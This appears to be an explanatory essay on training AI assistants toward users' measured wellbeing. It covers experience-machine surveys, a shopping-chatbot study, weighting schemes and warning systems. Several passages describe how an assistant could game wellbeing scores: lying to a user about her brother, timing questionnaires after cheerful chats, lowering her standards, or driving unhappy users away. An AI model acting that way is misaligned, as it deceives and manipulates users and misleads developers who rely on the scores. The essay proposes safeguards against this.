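If a high wellbeing score were all that mattered, an assistant could do its job by deceiving people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse to enter it, because they want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person. If he was right, something besides experience matters to them.

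Later experiments cast doubt on what refusing the machine shows. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told American students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 87% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers (2014) found that about 84% of people refused Nozick's original offer. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who already spent half his time in the machine, slightly more than half chose the machine.

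Much of people's reluctance to plug in therefore seems to be reluctance to give up the lives they have. But the results also don't fit the view that only pleasure matters, since about half of De Brigard's students would have left a pleasant life without knowing what would replace it.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with two less drastic offers. About 29% of people said they would enter the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89% would take a pill that made them function better in the real world. Most people seem happy to accept help with feeling better if it comes from improving their actual lives.

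An assistant could keep someone's wellbeing score high by deceiving them. Suppose Marta's brother has dropped out of his course, and the assistant that handles her emails hides this and tells her he is getting excellent marks. Her life satisfaction stays high. Even people who would enter Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a happy life, might object, because Marta never chose the illusion. Developers who aimed at wellbeing scores would therefore need a separate rule against deception, and would have to follow it even when a lie would raise the scores.

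### Scores that rise for the wrong reasons

An assistant could also raise Marta's scores without lying to her or improving her life. It could ask for them just after a cheerful conversation. It could tell her about people with much harder lives, so that her own looks like an 8 instead of a 7. It could raise the average score across all its users by annoying the least happy ones until they leave. Nobody would have to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour comes before high scores.

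Some of these tricks would probably work better than others. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier rated their lives higher. But in nine later experiments, Yap, Lucas and colleagues found that mood had little effect on life satisfaction. Answers about how people felt yesterday may be easier to influence, since a pleasant evening with a chatbot would count towards them. Lowering people's standards may be the most effective trick, and it would be difficult to detect because people whose standards had fallen would sincerely rate their lives higher.

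The closest evidence comes from the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which a language model played the customers during training. One chatbot learned from the model's immediate ratings, and another from ratings it gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Real people then tried the chatbots. Among users of the chatbot trained on later ratings, those who were more satisfied straight after choosing had generally made better purchases. Among users of the one trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant relation between satisfaction and the quality of the purchase. By training that chatbot to raise satisfaction, the developers had made satisfaction a worse guide to whether customers got what they needed. With about 100 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak relation.

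Hindsight ratings worked there because a chatbot's words can't change whether a television has 8K resolution. Measured wellbeing has no such independent outcome, because the person reporting it has been talking to the assistant for months, and those conversations could affect what they report.

Developers could make manipulation harder by having an independent organisation ask the questions at random times, and by following up with people who stop using the assistant. They could also keep one measure out of training, such as how often people see their friends, and check whether it improves along with the scores. If life satisfaction rose while people saw their friends less often, the developers would have good reason to investigate.

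### Who chooses the measure

A company that chooses whether its assistant aims at life satisfaction or affect is choosing between theories of a good life for everyone who uses it. Users might never hear about the choice, and would notice only that the assistant kept giving them reasons to stay near their friends, or to take the better job.

Governments could make the choice instead, but that has its own dangers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites China, where the law requires AI systems to follow the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. The paper, written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that users and communities should decide for themselves what counts as flourishing. It distinguishes guidance that someone has agreed to from goals that experts impose. People should be able to choose an assistant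 that simply follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term plans.

Anderson and colleagues similarly propose an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Making the mode optional answers much of the worry about paternalism, though Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels can still steer people. The people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may also be the least likely to switch the mode on.

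Privacy is another problem. To tell whether the assistant or a break-up caused Marta's bad month, developers would need to know about the break-up. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. They add that companies already train systems on measures such as how often people come back, and that these also affect people's lives but nobody checks them for harm. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but a monthly record of someone's moods is still sensitive.

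### What researchers have proposed and built

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. An assistant can follow every safety rule and still do nothing to help its user live well. Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at each stage of development. Developers would select training texts that show good relationships and sound moral reasoning. They would give assistants a memory that puts a user's long-term projects ahead of passing impulses, and test whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent on it.

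They also suggest looking for early signs of later flourishing, since long studies are slow. These include whether people feel more capable, more in control and closer to others, and whether they can later do a task alone. The students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot would have failed that last test within days.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, using the example of someone who keeps asking whether the person they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after six weeks of hearing it, the person asking has put off facing the truth.

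| Training signal | How it would work here | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing | Reward replies that help the person live with not knowing | Researchers must first show that these features lead to better lives |
| Predict how things will turn out from part of a conversation | Lower the score once the chat starts to look like the start of a long delay | Somebody still has to define a good outcome |
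| Compare whole series of conversations by how they ended | Prefer those that end in clarity over those that end in regret | Collecting the outcomes is slow and expensive |

Both papers are proposals, and neither tests an assistant of this kind. AI models may not yet be good enough at judging long conversations to provide the signals. *PRMB* (2026) tested reward models on multi-session counselling and found that they struggled to match counsellors' preferences.

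Social media companies have already tried to aim at measured wellbeing. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes how Facebook asked panels of users which interactions were meaningful to them and tried to build a wellbeing measure for its feed from their answers. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook employees warned that the resulting changes had made the platform an angrier place. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) still listed long-term wellbeing as a major open problem, because nobody had a good way to define it for a particular setting, measure it in a working product and improve it over months or years.

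Several chatbots designed to improve wellbeing already exist, and researchers have used wellbeing scores to evaluate them. The Flourish trial provides the best evidence of the three studies here because it had a randomised control group. Students who had the app felt a greater sense of belonging at their university over time, while the control group's sense of belonging stayed about the same.

*GROW* (2026) reports on an AI coach that students used for only a week, without a control group, so any change might reflect the coach's novelty or the time of term. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of a mental health chatbot called Ash over their first four weeks, comparing each person with themselves over time. People often look for support when they feel unusually bad, so many would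 have improved anyway. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Using scores to evaluate a finished chatbot is also much safer than training it on them, because a chatbot that was never trained on the scores has had no chance to learn how to influence answers to the questionnaire.

### Letting people set the weights

Developers could keep wellbeing measures but let each person decide how much each one counts. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues developed a method for this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They listed 136 aspects of wellbeing and had about 4,600 Americans choose between options that offered more of some and less of others. They used these choices to estimate how much weight people gave each aspect. Family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values all ranked high, along with happiness and life satisfaction.

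Suppose Marta's choices imply weights of 0.5 for her family's wellbeing, 0.2 for her life satisfaction and 0.3 for her affect. If moving raises her family's wellbeing by 0.4 SD and, as in the earlier table, raises her life satisfaction by 0.25 SD and lowers her affect by 0.5 SD, the weighted total is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.5, or +0.10. The assistant would support the move, although it would have opposed it if it had aimed only to improve her affect.

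The weights come from imaginary choices, so they can contain the same mistakes as other predictions. Marta may give affect a low weight because she can't imagine how much loneliness hurts. The aspects also overlap, since her life satisfaction depends partly on how her family is doing. The method adds up scale answers, so Bond and Lang's objection still applies.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey favours equivalent income, a measure that avoids scale answers. It is the income that a person would find just as good as their present situation if everything else in their life were at an agreed reference level, such as good health. If the reference is living near one's friends, Marta's equivalent income at home is 3,000 a month, because she earns that much and her friends are nearby. In the new city she earns 4,000, with her rent covered by the allowance, and would give up at most 800 of it to have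 her friends nearby. Her equivalent income there is 3,200, so by her own priorities the move is an improvement.

Her equivalent income doesn't fall just because she gets used to the salary or starts comparing herself with richer colleagues. But few people can say what their friends' company is worth per month, and somebody still has to choose the reference level. Equivalent income also depends on people's preferences, so a person who has learned to expect little may put a low price on things they badly need.

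### Wellbeing as a warning

An assistant could instead do what people ask and use their wellbeing scores only to notice when something is going wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. It would first slow down and mention the pattern, and suggest outside help only if things got worse. The user could tell it to carry on.

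A warning needs much less data than training does, because it only has to detect large changes. Suppose again that Marta's weekly ratings vary by about a point. Her four-week average then varies by about half a point, if the weekly variations are independent. If the assistant warns her whenever that average is at least a point below her usual level, it will raise a false alarm about once every three years. If her life satisfaction drops by a point and stays there, the assistant has a 50% chance of detecting the drop in any four-week period and about an 88% chance within twelve weeks. It would miss small declines, and also very slow ones if it kept updating its estimate of her usual level.

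The assistant also wouldn't need to know what caused the drop, because it could ask. It would have less reason to manipulate Marta's scores, as long as its developers didn't reward it for raising few alarms. Suppose it tells her she has rated her life a point lower than usual for a month, and asks whether she wants to change anything. She might decide to visit her sister every other weekend. Or she might say she knows she is lonely, and that her brother has two years left at university.
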